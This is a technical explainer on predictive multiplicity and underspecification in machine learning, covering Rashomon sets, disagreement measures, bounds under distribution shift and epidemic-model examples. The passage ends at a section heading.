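# Predictive multiplicity and underspecification: when equally well-fit models behave differently

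## What it means for several models to fit the same data equally well

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several statistical or machine-learning models fit the same data about equally well but give conflicting predictions for individual cases. Underspecification is a closely related property of a training procedure that could return any of many models that score equally well on ordinary tests and has no other basis for choosing among them. Both matter when someone judges a model by its overall score and then relies on its individual predictions, or uses it on inputs unlike those used to compute the score.

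A case small enough to check by hand shows the difficulty. Take five points, at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with y equal to x. The line f(x) = x passes through all five. So does the curve

g(x) = x + 0.01 · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4),

because the added product is zero at each of the five points. Between 0 and 4 the line and the curve never differ by more than 0.04, so a few more measurements in that stretch would hardly tell them apart. Past the last point they part quickly. At x = 6 the line gives 6 and the curve 13.2; at x = 10 the line gives 10 and the curve about 312. Any other number in place of 0.01 yields yet another curve through the same points. Most people would pick the line, and they would often be right, but they bring the preference for straight lines with them. The five points do not supply it.

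### Training, testing and inputs from elsewhere

In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters (or weights in a neural network), that takes an input such as a photograph or a loan application and returns an output such as a label. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the training loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. A flexible enough model can have a very low training loss because it has memorised those examples, so practitioners keep some examples out of training and later measure the model's error on them, called the held-out error.

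Training examples and ordinary test examples come from the same population of inputs, called the training distribution, so held-out error estimates how well the model will do on more inputs of the same kind. Shifted inputs come from a different population, such as scans from another hospital's machine or loan applications from a country the training data did not cover. In the small example above, the training distribution covers x from 0 to 4, so x = 6 is a shifted input.

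The data and the loss do not by themselves determine which model training produces. In *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) list other decisions a developer has to make, including how to prepare the data, which family of models to use, when to stop training, and how to set the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each adjustment during training. Each decision has several plausible answers, and each combination yields a distinct model. The model also depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separate three such choices for neural networks: the starting weights, the order in which training runs through the data, and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts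 of the network at each step. A developer can justify a hyperparameter setting, but nobody can justify one seed over another before seeing the results, so varying the seed is a convenient way to test what the data and the method leave undetermined.

### Breiman and the Rashomon set

A single class of functions often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four witnesses give contradictory accounts of a violent death.

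Breiman's plainest example is linear regression. An analyst has 30 candidate variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and usually many of them have an error within 1 percent of the lowest, whether it is measured on the training data or on a test set. Breiman wrote out three such equations for illustration. Of the fourteen variables they use, only one appears twice, so each equation would give the analyst a different answer about which variables matter. Other kinds of model behaved similarly. Removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from random weights, the runs ended in 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

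The observation is older than the name, and Breiman quotes a 1989 textbook by McCullagh and Nelder that makes the same point. He used it to criticize statisticians of the time, who often assumed a form for the process behind their data, fitted it, and drew conclusions about nature from the fitted coefficients. If a rival model with different coefficients fits equally well, the fit cannot support those conclusions. Breiman's concern was explanation, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) extended it to prediction, where the choice of model can affect individuals. An applicant may be denied a loan under one model and get it under another that is just as accurate.

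Later work made the idea exact. Let F be the class of models under consideration, L(f) the loss of a model f, and f₀ the model in F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }.

If the best model errs on 10 percent of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that errs on at most 11 percent.

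The person applying the definition must choose the class F, the data used to compute the loss, and the tolerance ε. The class can be narrow, such as decision trees of a given depth, or it can include several types of model, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) allows. Marx and colleagues compute the loss on training data, whereas Apicella and colleagues use held-out data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends keeping ε small enough that the extra loss has little or no practical significance. Marx and colleagues argue that zero would usually be too strict, since a model that is slightly worse on the training data may perform better in deployment. A Rashomon set always depends on these choices, so a claim that a problem "has many good models" means little unless it specifies them.

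For a few model classes, a computer can list the whole set of equally well-fit models. The best-known case is sparse decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions. Even for these, exact algorithms need time and memory that grow exponentially with the depth of the tree and the number of features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ candidate trees for a depth of four and only 20 features.

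A neural network's weights are real numbers, so there are infinitely many candidate models. Some of them have different weights but give the same output on every input. The d hidden units in a layer can be put in d! different orders without changing the function the network computes, so a layer of ten units gives 3,628,800 versions of one network. With the common ReLU activation, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the function also stays the same if the weights going into a unit are multiplied by any positive factor and the outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free factor per unit.

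*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these exact symmetries along with weaker ones that matter more here. The weaker symmetries are changes to the weights that preserve the outputs on a given batch of data, or the average loss over a given distribution, but guarantee nothing about other data. The line and the curve through five points are related in this way. The survey also reports that low-loss paths connect networks from independent training runs, so good solutions are not isolated points in weight space. These paths alone do not prove that the solutions behave differently, because exact symmetries can produce such paths too.

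Researchers fall back on sampling, training the same architecture many times with different seeds and keeping the models whose loss lies within ε of the best one found. This empirical Rashomon set contains only models that the training procedure reaches, so it can miss much of the full Rashomon set of the class F. The sampled set is the right one for predicting what the next training run will produce, but finding out whether the data determine the answer requires the full set.

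### Many models, conflicting predictions, different grounds

The phrase "Rashomon effect" covers three situations that do not imply one another, and Apicella and colleagues name each one. In solution-space multiplicity, a problem has many near-best models. In predictive multiplicity, near-best models give conflicting predictions for the same input. In decision-basis multiplicity, near-best models give the same prediction but rely on different features of the input.

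Conflicting predictions do not require any slack in the tolerance. Marx and colleagues place 100 points at the corners of a square, 25 to a corner, with positive labels at two opposite corners and negative labels at the other two. No straight line separates the positives from the negatives, and the best a linear classifier can do is to get 75 points right. Four classifiers reach 75, each by getting a different corner wrong. Any two of them contradict each other on 50 points, although all four are exactly tied for best. (Ambiguity and discrepancy are the usual measures of how much the models in a Rashomon set contradict a reference model.)

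Apicella and colleagues found that a larger set of good models can have less conflict than a smaller one. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, runs that differed only in data order or in dropout generally gave larger Rashomon sets (sets of near-best networks), and those networks mostly agreed. Runs that differed in their starting weights gave smaller sets with more conflict. Conflict also varied by task. At least two of the near-best networks gave different labels on up to about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, but typically on fewer than 20 percent in Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. These shares can only rise as a pool grows, because an image counts if even one network labels it differently. They do not mean that two networks picked at random would differ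 on half the images.

Models can also make the same predictions in different ways, which is harder to detect. In an example from Marx and colleagues, two classifiers label every training point identically, but one relies on feature x₁ and the other on x₂. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports policies (rules for choosing actions) that were trained on the same expert's data and produced identical observable behaviour, but differed in their internal representations. Such differences are harmless on the training distribution. But if x₁ and x₂ are correlated throughout the training data and diverge elsewhere, classifiers that agreed on every held-out example will start to contradict each other there. Evidence about how a model reaches its predictions is weaker than evidence about the predictions themselves, however. Apicella and colleagues compare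 attribution maps, which score how much each input feature contributes to a prediction, and caution that low overlap between two maps does not establish that the networks work by different mechanisms.

### When the right answers come from another system

The right answers so far have come from the world, but in imitation they come from a target, the person or system whose behaviour a model, the imitator, is trained to reproduce. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another system, the teacher. Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning on records of what a demonstrator did in various situations, so that it predicts the demonstrator's next action. Some proposals use many rounds of imitation. Iterated amplification, for example, repeatedly trains a model to imitate an overseer who has help from copies of the previous model. An imitator is usually judged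 successful if it has low imitation error on held-out data or, where outputs are discrete, high fidelity, meaning the share of inputs on which imitator and target give the same output.

A low imitation error does not show that an imitator is a copy of its target, even when the labels have no noise. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes and remarks that problems without noise may not show the effect to the same extent. This gives some reason to expect a closer copy when the target always returns the same output for the same input, since a developer who can query it freely can collect as many noiseless labels as the budget allows. But the five points on a line had no noise either, and they still left the models unconstrained beyond x = 4. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens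 of Model Multiplicity*, make the corresponding argument about imitators that an attacker builds by querying someone else's model: the queries constrain the imitator only on a finite part of the input space, and many imitators with comparable fidelity remain possible.

If the class F contains the target, the target belongs to the Rashomon set, because its imitation error is zero. The imitator is also a member, so how faithful it is depends on how much two members can differ, and on which inputs.

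Researchers hold three views on how much the differences between equally well-fit models matter. One is that a good fit leaves behaviour on new inputs undetermined, so a low imitation error is poor evidence of what an imitator does away from its training distribution. Another is that the differences between training runs are mostly noise, which flips individual answers without changing how well a model does overall. The third, Rudin's, is that having many good models is useful because some of them are likely to be simple enough to understand. But Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, add that developers who can choose among models must justify their choice.

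## How disagreement between equally good models is measured

Every measure of conflict between near-best models starts from a count of the inputs on which two models differ. For models f and g and inputs x₁ to xₙ, the pairwise disagreement is

d(f, g) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If g is a target and f its imitator, then 1 − d(f, g) is the fidelity, as Baltz and colleagues define it. The right answers do not appear in the formula, so a developer can compute disagreement on inputs that nobody has labelled.

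A Rashomon set may contain millions of models, and pairwise disagreement covers two. Marx and colleagues proposed two measures for the whole set R(ε), both relative to a reference model f₀, usually the one with the lowest loss:

ambiguity = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over f in R(ε) of 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over f in R(ε) of (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas differ only in whether the maximum over models is taken before or after averaging over inputs. Ambiguity allows a different model to conflict with the deployed one on each input, while discrepancy counts only the conflicts from a single model, so discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity. In practice, discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer replaced the deployed model with an equally good one. Ambiguity is the share of people whose cases at least one equally good model would have decided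 differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that ambiguity is also the share of predictions a developer would withhold if they withheld every contested one.

### A worked example

Suppose a reference model assigns one of two labels to each of ten inputs and is wrong on inputs 2, 4 and 6. Three competing models each differ from the reference model on two inputs, correcting one of its mistakes and introducing a new one.

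| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Inputs that differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% | none |
| Rival A | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% | 1, 2 |
| Rival B | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% | 3, 4 |
| Rival C | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% | 5, 6 |

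The rival model that differs most from the reference model does so on two of the ten inputs, so discrepancy is 20%. On each of inputs 1 to 6, at least one rival differs from the reference, so ambiguity is 60%.

Discrepancy depends on which model serves as the reference. Rivals A and B disagree on inputs 1 to 4, so discrepancy would be 40% with A as the reference. Ambiguity would remain 60% with any of the four models as the reference, because an input counts whenever any of the models disagree on it.

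Adding models to the set never lowers ambiguity, because an input on which some model already disagrees with the reference still counts. Suppose we add four more rivals that also score 70%, each flipping the prediction on input 2 and on a different one of inputs 7, 8, 9 and 10. Discrepancy stays at 20%, because each new rival differs from the reference on only two inputs, but ambiguity rises to 100%. In general, ambiguity can be as large as the number of rivals times the discrepancy, up to 100%.

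*Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) gives a more extreme case, with 1,000 inputs and a tolerance of one mistake. A rich enough class contains, for each input, a model that is wrong only on that input. Ambiguity relative to a perfect reference model is then 100%, while discrepancy is 0.1%. Baltz and colleagues found a similar gap among thousands of sampled copies of one model. Ambiguity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many models were compared, and it doesn't measure how often two typical models in the set would disagree.

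Averages come closer to that. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) defines an input's conflict ratio as the share of models on the minority side, which runs from 0 to 0.5, and reports the share of inputs whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, that share is 60% for the four models in the table, since one model in four dissents on each of inputs 1 to 6. After the four extra rivals join, only input 2 has a ratio above 0.2, so the share falls to 10%, even though ordinary ambiguity rises to 100%.

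*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) uses obscurity, the average rate at which models in the set disagree with the reference model. In the table, obscurity is 20%. Self-consistency is the chance that two randomly drawn models agree on a given input. Singh and Castillo (2026) extend it to Rashomon sets in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. Two different models from the table agree on 70% of the ten inputs on average. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) list two dozen such measures and mark those that cannot fall as the set grows, which include ambiguity and discrepancy but not obscurity or self-consistency.

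A figure for a whole dataset can also hide that some groups receive conflicting predictions more often than others. Marx and colleagues studied COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict rearrest. For violent crime, linear models within one percentage point of the best gave conflicting predictions to 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

### Conflict between scores

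Many classifiers produce a score before they produce a label, such as a probability of 0.51 that a borrower will repay. If two models give the same borrower scores of 0.49 and 0.51, they nearly agree, but a cut-off at 0.5 turns those scores into opposite labels. Hsu and Calmon found ambiguity of 38% on COMPAS and 50% on a dataset of high-school students for networks within 0.05 of the lowest loss. They attribute these high figures to the networks scoring most people near the middle. Two models can also assign the same label when their scores are far apart, such as 0.55 and 0.95.

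A simple remedy is to count a conflict only if the score moves by at least a chosen amount, as *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* does in its versions of ambiguity and discrepancy. Another is to report the gap between the highest and lowest score that any model in the set gives an input. Rashomon capacity, Hsu and Calmon's own measure, also works with more than two classes. For an input x it is

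m(x) = 2^C(x), with C(x) = sup over P of inf over q of E[ D(f(x) ‖ q) ].

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that model f gives to the c classes, P is a set of weights on the models in R(ε), E is the average under those weights, and q is a list of class probabilities that serves as a centre. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ), which measures in bits how far the distribution p lies from q. For given weights, the spread of the scores is their average divergence from the centre that makes this average smallest. C(x) is the largest spread that any choice of weights can give. In information theory this quantity is the capacity of a communication channel, which gives the measure its name. The exponent puts it on a scale from 1, when all models give identical scores, to c, when each class has some model that is certain of it.

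Suppose two models give an applicant a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of repaying. By symmetry, the best centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the weights are equal, so C = 0.1 · log₂(0.2) + 0.9 · log₂(1.8) ≈ 0.53, and the capacity is 2^0.53, or about 1.44. For scores of 0.49 and 0.51, the capacity is about 1.0002, but it rises to 2 if a cut-off between the scores first turns them into different labels.

The capacity scale is compressed at the lower end, so small values are easy to underrate. Hsu and Calmon warn that a capacity above 1.1 may already reflect a significant difference. Two models that give the same person scores of roughly 0.29 and 0.71 are enough to produce a capacity of about 1.1. They trained 1,000 networks on COMPAS, kept those within 0.005 of the lowest loss, and looked for people with a capacity above 1.2. One was a 49-year-old whose scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.89.

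A few outliers can determine capacity, a weakness it shares with ambiguity. Hsu and Calmon prove that, for a given input, at most c models are enough to reproduce the capacity of the entire set, where c is the number of classes. With two classes, these are the models with the highest and lowest scores, and the distribution of the other models' scores between them has no effect. Adding models to the set also cannot lower capacity. Hsu and Calmon recommend reporting conflict in both scores and labels.

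None of these measures detects a mistake that all the models share. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) stress this in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* when discussing which predictions to send to a human expert. Models that imitate a target may likewise agree with one another on an input and all differ from the target there.

### How far apart two close imitators can be

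A common target does limit how much its imitators can disagree. Suppose f and g each differ from the target t on at most a share e of inputs. Wherever f and g differ from each other, they cannot both match t, so at least one of them is wrong. The share of inputs on which they differ is therefore no larger than their two error shares added together:

d(f, g) ≤ d(f, t) + d(g, t) ≤ 2e.

Two imitators with 99% fidelity can therefore disagree on at most 2% of inputs from the distribution used to measure fidelity. This bound holds for any architecture, training method or number of labels, but it depends on the true value of e, which a developer can only estimate from held-out data.

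Marx and colleagues proved the version that uses the dataset's labels in place of the target. Discrepancy is at most 2L(f₀) + ε, where L(f₀) is the best model's error rate and ε is the tolerance. If the best model errs on 10% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, no model in the set disagrees with it on more than 21% of cases. Their example of four tied classifiers on the corners of a square reaches this bound, with an error rate of 25% and a discrepancy of 50%.

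With two labels there is an exact formula. Two models differ wherever exactly one of them is wrong, so

d(f, g) = error of f + error of g − 2 · (share on which both are wrong).

In the table, rivals A and B share only the mistake on input 6, so they disagree on 30% + 30% − 20% = 40% of inputs. Models that tend to make the same mistakes disagree much less than the maximum of 2e. Singh and Castillo found this in simple scoring models that they fitted to 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons to predict reoffending, which disagreed considerably less than the worst case allowed. For inputs from the training distribution, 2e is therefore an upper limit on disagreement but a poor estimate of how much a developer will find.

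No such limit applies to ambiguity. Suppose 100 imitators each have 99% fidelity, and each is wrong on a different 1% of the inputs. Any two of them differ on only 2% of the inputs, but for every input, one of the imitators differs from the target.

### Why the bound fails on shifted inputs

The error e is an average over the training distribution, so it can be small even when the error in a rare region is large. Let P(A) and Q(A) be the shares of training and deployment inputs that fall in a region A. Suppose no region is more than w times as common in deployment as in training, so that Q(A) ≤ w · P(A) for every A. If A is the set of inputs on which f and g differ, then P(A) is at most 2e, so Q(A) is at most 2ew.

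If e is 1% and w is 5, two imitators may differ on up to 10% of deployment inputs. If w is 50, the bound is 100%, so it no longer limits how much they can differ. w can easily be that large when an input has many parts, because the ratios multiply. For example, if an input has 20 independent parts and one value of each part becomes twice as common, the input that combines those 20 values becomes about a million times as common. If deployment inputs fall where the training distribution has no mass, no finite w exists, so there is no bound. Two imitators can then have zero error on the training distribution and differ on every new input, as the line and the curve in the opening example did beyond x = 4.

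In a simple example, one imitator matches its target everywhere, and a second matches the same target except in a region that holds 0.5% of training inputs, where it is always wrong. Their fidelities on the training distribution are 100% and 99.5%, and a held-out sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about five from the region. Most developers would treat the two as interchangeable. If half of all deployment inputs fall in that region, it is 100 times as common as in training, and the two imitators disagree on half of all deployment inputs. With e at 0.5% and w at 100, the bound 2ew gives 100%, because it allows for both imitators being wrong on different inputs. Using their actual errors instead gives (0% + 0.5%) × 100 = 50%, which equals the actual disagreement.

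A developer could discover this by running both imitators on deployment inputs. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that the conflict ratio needs no labels, so it can be used on new data after release. The developer would learn that the imitators differ, but not which one is faithful to the target. If both imitators were wrong in the same way throughout the region, they would agree there, and only the target's own answers would reveal the error.

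### Finding the models

All the set-wide measures require a set of near-best models, so someone has to decide how far a model's loss may exceed the lowest loss. Hsu and Calmon suggest basing this tolerance on a confidence interval around the lowest loss, since a finite test set cannot separate models whose losses differ by less than that. The tolerance then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases.

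Drawing models at random from the whole class would almost never find one in the Rashomon set. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate that even large Rashomon sets of decision trees make up about 10⁻³⁷ percent of all the trees in the class. Researchers instead use several methods that each find a different part of the set. If every model they collect meets the loss limit, an incomplete collection can understate ambiguity, discrepancy and capacity but cannot overstate them. Averages such as the conflict ratio can be too high or too low.

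Enumerating sparse decision trees exactly soon takes too much computation, so Heile and colleagues built a faster approximation called PRAXIS. At each possible split of the data, PRAXIS uses a quick method to complete the tree on both sides and discards the split if the result would exceed the permitted loss. It can miss a good tree when the quick completion is poor, but in their tests it usually found almost all the good trees. Averages over even a perfect list are biased because, as Frohnapfel and colleagues note, they give every tree equal weight, including trees that ordinary training would hardly ever produce.

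Ambiguity and discrepancy can sometimes be measured exactly without listing every near-best model. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues used integer programming, an organised form of exhaustive search. To compute ambiguity, they found the most accurate classifier that contradicts the reference on each person, and checked whether its error fell within the tolerance. To compute discrepancy, they found the near-best classifier that agrees with the reference least often. On the COMPAS data for any rearrest, with a tolerance of one percentage point, they found ambiguity of 44% and discrepancy of 17%. A pool of 1,100 linear models, made by varying the penalties on large coefficients, gave only 10% and 7%. They conclude that although such a pool can reveal conflict, finding none in it does not prove that none exists.

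For neural networks, the usual method is retraining with new seeds. This favours the models that the training procedure tends to reach, so it can understate how much equally good models disagree. Varying the training data as well can reduce this error. Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the labels of half the test points were as random as coin flips. A pool of 10,000 decision trees, all trained on the same 8,000 points, severely understated the conflict on those test points, presumably because the trees had learned the same chance patterns from one sample. A pool of 200 trees, each trained on a new random draw of 800 of the 8,000 training points, came much closer to the true level of conflict. On COMPAS, 500 retrained trees gave an ambiguity of 0.48, compared with 0.52 for a complete list of over two million trees.

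Heile and colleagues, by contrast, report that training on random draws from the data misses many models in the Rashomon set. Both findings can be true, because a small, varied pool of models may reveal most of the inputs on which predictions conflict while missing most of the trees that produce those conflicts.

Retraining large networks takes a lot of compute, and *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) offers a faster method. It starts with one trained network and randomly switches off parts of it at prediction time. Each random pattern gives a new model without further training. The paper reports speed-ups of 20 to 5,000 times over methods such as retraining. The share of the network switched off has to be small, or the loss rises and the new models no longer count as equally good. Including such models may make the measured disagreement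 too high. The method is also biased toward measuring too little disagreement, because every model is a version of the same network, and solutions that training from a different starting point would have reached are likely to be missing.

Adversarial weight perturbation is a deliberate search for models that make conflicting predictions. Hsu and Calmon take a trained network, an input and a class, and adjust the weights step by step to raise the network's score for that class on that input. They stop when the overall loss reaches the limit, then repeat this for every other class. This yielded higher capacities than training 100 networks from different seeds. They also tried giving one training example a false label and retraining, but the false label had little effect on the new networks.

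Perturbation suits a worst-case question about a particular person because it searches for the most extreme scores possible within the loss limit. It can still understate them, since the search moves in small steps from one starting network and may miss more extreme scores elsewhere. It also does not show how likely an ordinary training run is to produce such a model. Because it tailors each model to a single input, the resulting models are a poor guide to discrepancy, which depends on how one model's predictions differ from the reference model's across many inputs.

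## The view that a good fit leaves behaviour on new inputs undetermined

Held-out error measures a model's performance only on inputs like those in its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) makes the best-known case that held-out error is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on other inputs. The paper applies the idea of underspecification to a whole pipeline, meaning the full procedure a developer follows to train and check a model. If a pipeline checks only held-out error, and the equally accurate models it can return behave differently on shifted inputs, it may return one that does badly on those inputs even though it could have returned one that does well.

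D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their pipeline enforces. A lender may want a model that still works in a recession and ignores irrelevant details on the application form. If the lender checks only held-out error, the pipeline enforces only accuracy on ordinary applications. Doctors also have such requirements, and *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines what happens when a prostate cancer risk model violates them.

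### Structural and underspecified failure

A model can also fail on shifted inputs when no equally well-fit model would avoid the failure. D'Amour and colleagues call this structural failure. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin cancer from photographs, which relied heavily on the surgical markings doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show. If so, a model that ignores the ink must make more mistakes on held-out photographs than one that uses it, so the best-fitting model has to rely on the ink. Even with a new seed or more photographs of the same kind, every run fails in the same way on photographs taken before a doctor has marked the skin.

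In an underspecified failure, a model that relies on the right features fits as well as models that rely on the wrong ones. Suppose the photographs show everything needed for the diagnosis, and that in both the training and held-out data every cancerous lesion has ink beside it and no harmless one does. A model that relies on the lesion and a model that relies on the ink then both classify every held-out photograph correctly. Only cancerous lesions without ink or harmless ones with it could distinguish the two models, and the data contain neither. A detail such as the random seed may determine which model training produces, so different runs can fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

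The remedies differ as well. To avoid a structural failure, a developer must accept a higher held-out error or change the data, such as by collecting it in several settings and looking for relationships that hold in all of them. In the underspecified case, the good model is as accurate on held-out data as the others, so the developer needs some other way to recognise it.

Structural failure cannot occur in imitation if the model class contains the target, the target always gives the same output for the same input, and the imitator receives everything the target receives. A perfect copy then has zero imitation error, so no misleading cue can produce a better fit, but unfaithful models can also reach zero error. Structural failure becomes possible when the target has information the imitator lacks. If the doctors had examined the patients, for example, an imitator trained to reproduce their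 diagnoses from photographs would do best by using any trace of that missing information, including the ink.

### Forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks

Underspecification does not require a large model. D'Amour and colleagues start with the SIR model of epidemics, which in their version has two unknown numbers. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected, and the rest, who have recovered. The number infected changes at the rate

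dI/dt = β · (S/N) · I − I/D,

where β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine that difference and almost nothing else about β and D.

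The later course of the epidemic depends on their product, R₀ = βD, which is the average number of people an early case infects. Infections peak when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/R₀, as Melikechi, Young and colleagues note in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021). Dividing the equation for I by the matching equation for S, dS/dt = −β · (S/N) · I, and integrating gives the share infected at that moment:

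peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀.

The table applies this formula to three imaginary diseases. In each, the number of infected people initially grows at 0.1 per day, doubling about once a week. These figures do not come from D'Amour and colleagues. The last column gives z, the share of people who ever catch the disease, from the standard SIR equation z = 1 − e^(−R₀z).

| Disease | β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth (per day) | R₀ | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
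|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 20 | 0.1 | 3 | 30% | 94% |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 15% | 80% |
| C | 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 31% |

In a city of a million people, about 153,000 would be infected at the peak of disease B and about 15,000 at the peak of disease C. The early curves differ slightly because the pool of susceptible people starts to shrink immediately. But when one person in 10,000 is infected, the growth rate has fallen only from 0.1 to about 0.09996 for B and 0.0996 for C, and no real case count is precise enough to show the difference.

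D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from the SIR equations and fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. Changing only the starting guess for D produced a wide variety of forecasts. Two of the plotted parameter pairs fit the observed period identically but predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The simulated epidemic followed the equations exactly, so a wrong choice of equations cannot explain the bad forecasts.

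Noise can make parameters hard to estimate well beyond the first few weeks of an epidemic. Melikechi and colleagues simulated an epidemic with an R₀ of 3 in a population of 10 million, added noise to the daily counts of new infections, and fitted the model 1,000 times. Their estimates of R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until more than half the population had caught the disease. The fitted parameter pairs lay close to a line along which the early growth rate is constant. Noise-free data would have determined both parameters uniquely, but in this example the noise prevented accurate estimates in practice.

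Epidemiologists faced the same problem during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Weitz and Dushoff (2014), in *Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, asked how much transmission came from the bodies of the dead, for example at funerals. In Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, several combinations of transmission from the living and from the dead fitted the early case counts equally well. These combinations forecast the same early growth without intervention, but different effects from safe burials. If a share ρ of transmission comes from the dead, ending that transmission multiplies R₀ by 1 − ρ. Contact tracing was consistent with a share between 10 and 30 percent, while an estimate for a 1995 outbreak was two thirds. Weitz and Dushoff could still conclude that ignoring transmission from the dead tends to make estimates of R₀ too low, because this held across the combinations they examined.

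Waiting for more data helps with some quantities. According to *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023), the peak's size and timing can be estimated much more accurately from data up to the peak than R₀ or the final size of the outbreak can. But hospitals have to prepare before the peak, so epidemic modellers also use other evidence. Clinical measurements of how long patients carry the virus help estimate D, and surveys of how many people each person meets a day help estimate β. An early blood survey could also distinguish disease B from disease C, since B would have about one recovered person for each person currently infected and C about five.

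### Two networks with the same error and different weak points

Neural networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights can fit the examples exactly. To see how this affects shifted inputs, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a random-feature model, a network simple enough to study with formulas. It has one hidden layer. The weights into that layer, W, are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights out of it. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the correct output is a linear function of the input, without noise. When several settings fit every example, training yields the one with the smallest sum of squared outgoing weights. Gradient descent gives the same result if the outgoing weights start at zero.

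The analysis lets the number of training examples, hidden units and dimensions grow together in fixed proportions. In that limit, two networks with independently drawn first layers have almost the same held-out mean squared error, E, but their mistakes often differ. The mean squared difference between their predictions would be 0 if they made identical mistakes and 2E if their mistakes were uncorrelated. D'Amour and colleagues found values fairly close to 2E over a wide range of network sizes. The difference was small only for networks with few hidden units relative to the number of examples.

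They then constructed a shift in the inputs that harms one network. Here each network acts roughly like a linear function plus noise, and the linear part is tilted slightly away from the true function. Ordinary inputs lie in all directions, so the tilt adds only a limited amount to the average error. The shift moves every input the same small distance along the tilt, at right angles to the direction in which the true answer changes, so the right answers stay the same. The network's answers all move in the same direction, and its error roughly triples. The other network is tilted in a different direction, so its error on the shifted inputs barely rises. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs agreed with the formulas.

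This result shows that a typical random draw of W produces a fragile model, which is a stronger finding than that one exists somewhere in the class. However, the researchers needed to know a network's weights to design the shift that harms it. There is no particular reason for a change in deployment, such as a new camera, to point along one network's tilt, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction would usually be nearly perpendicular to it.

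### Genetic predictors in a new population

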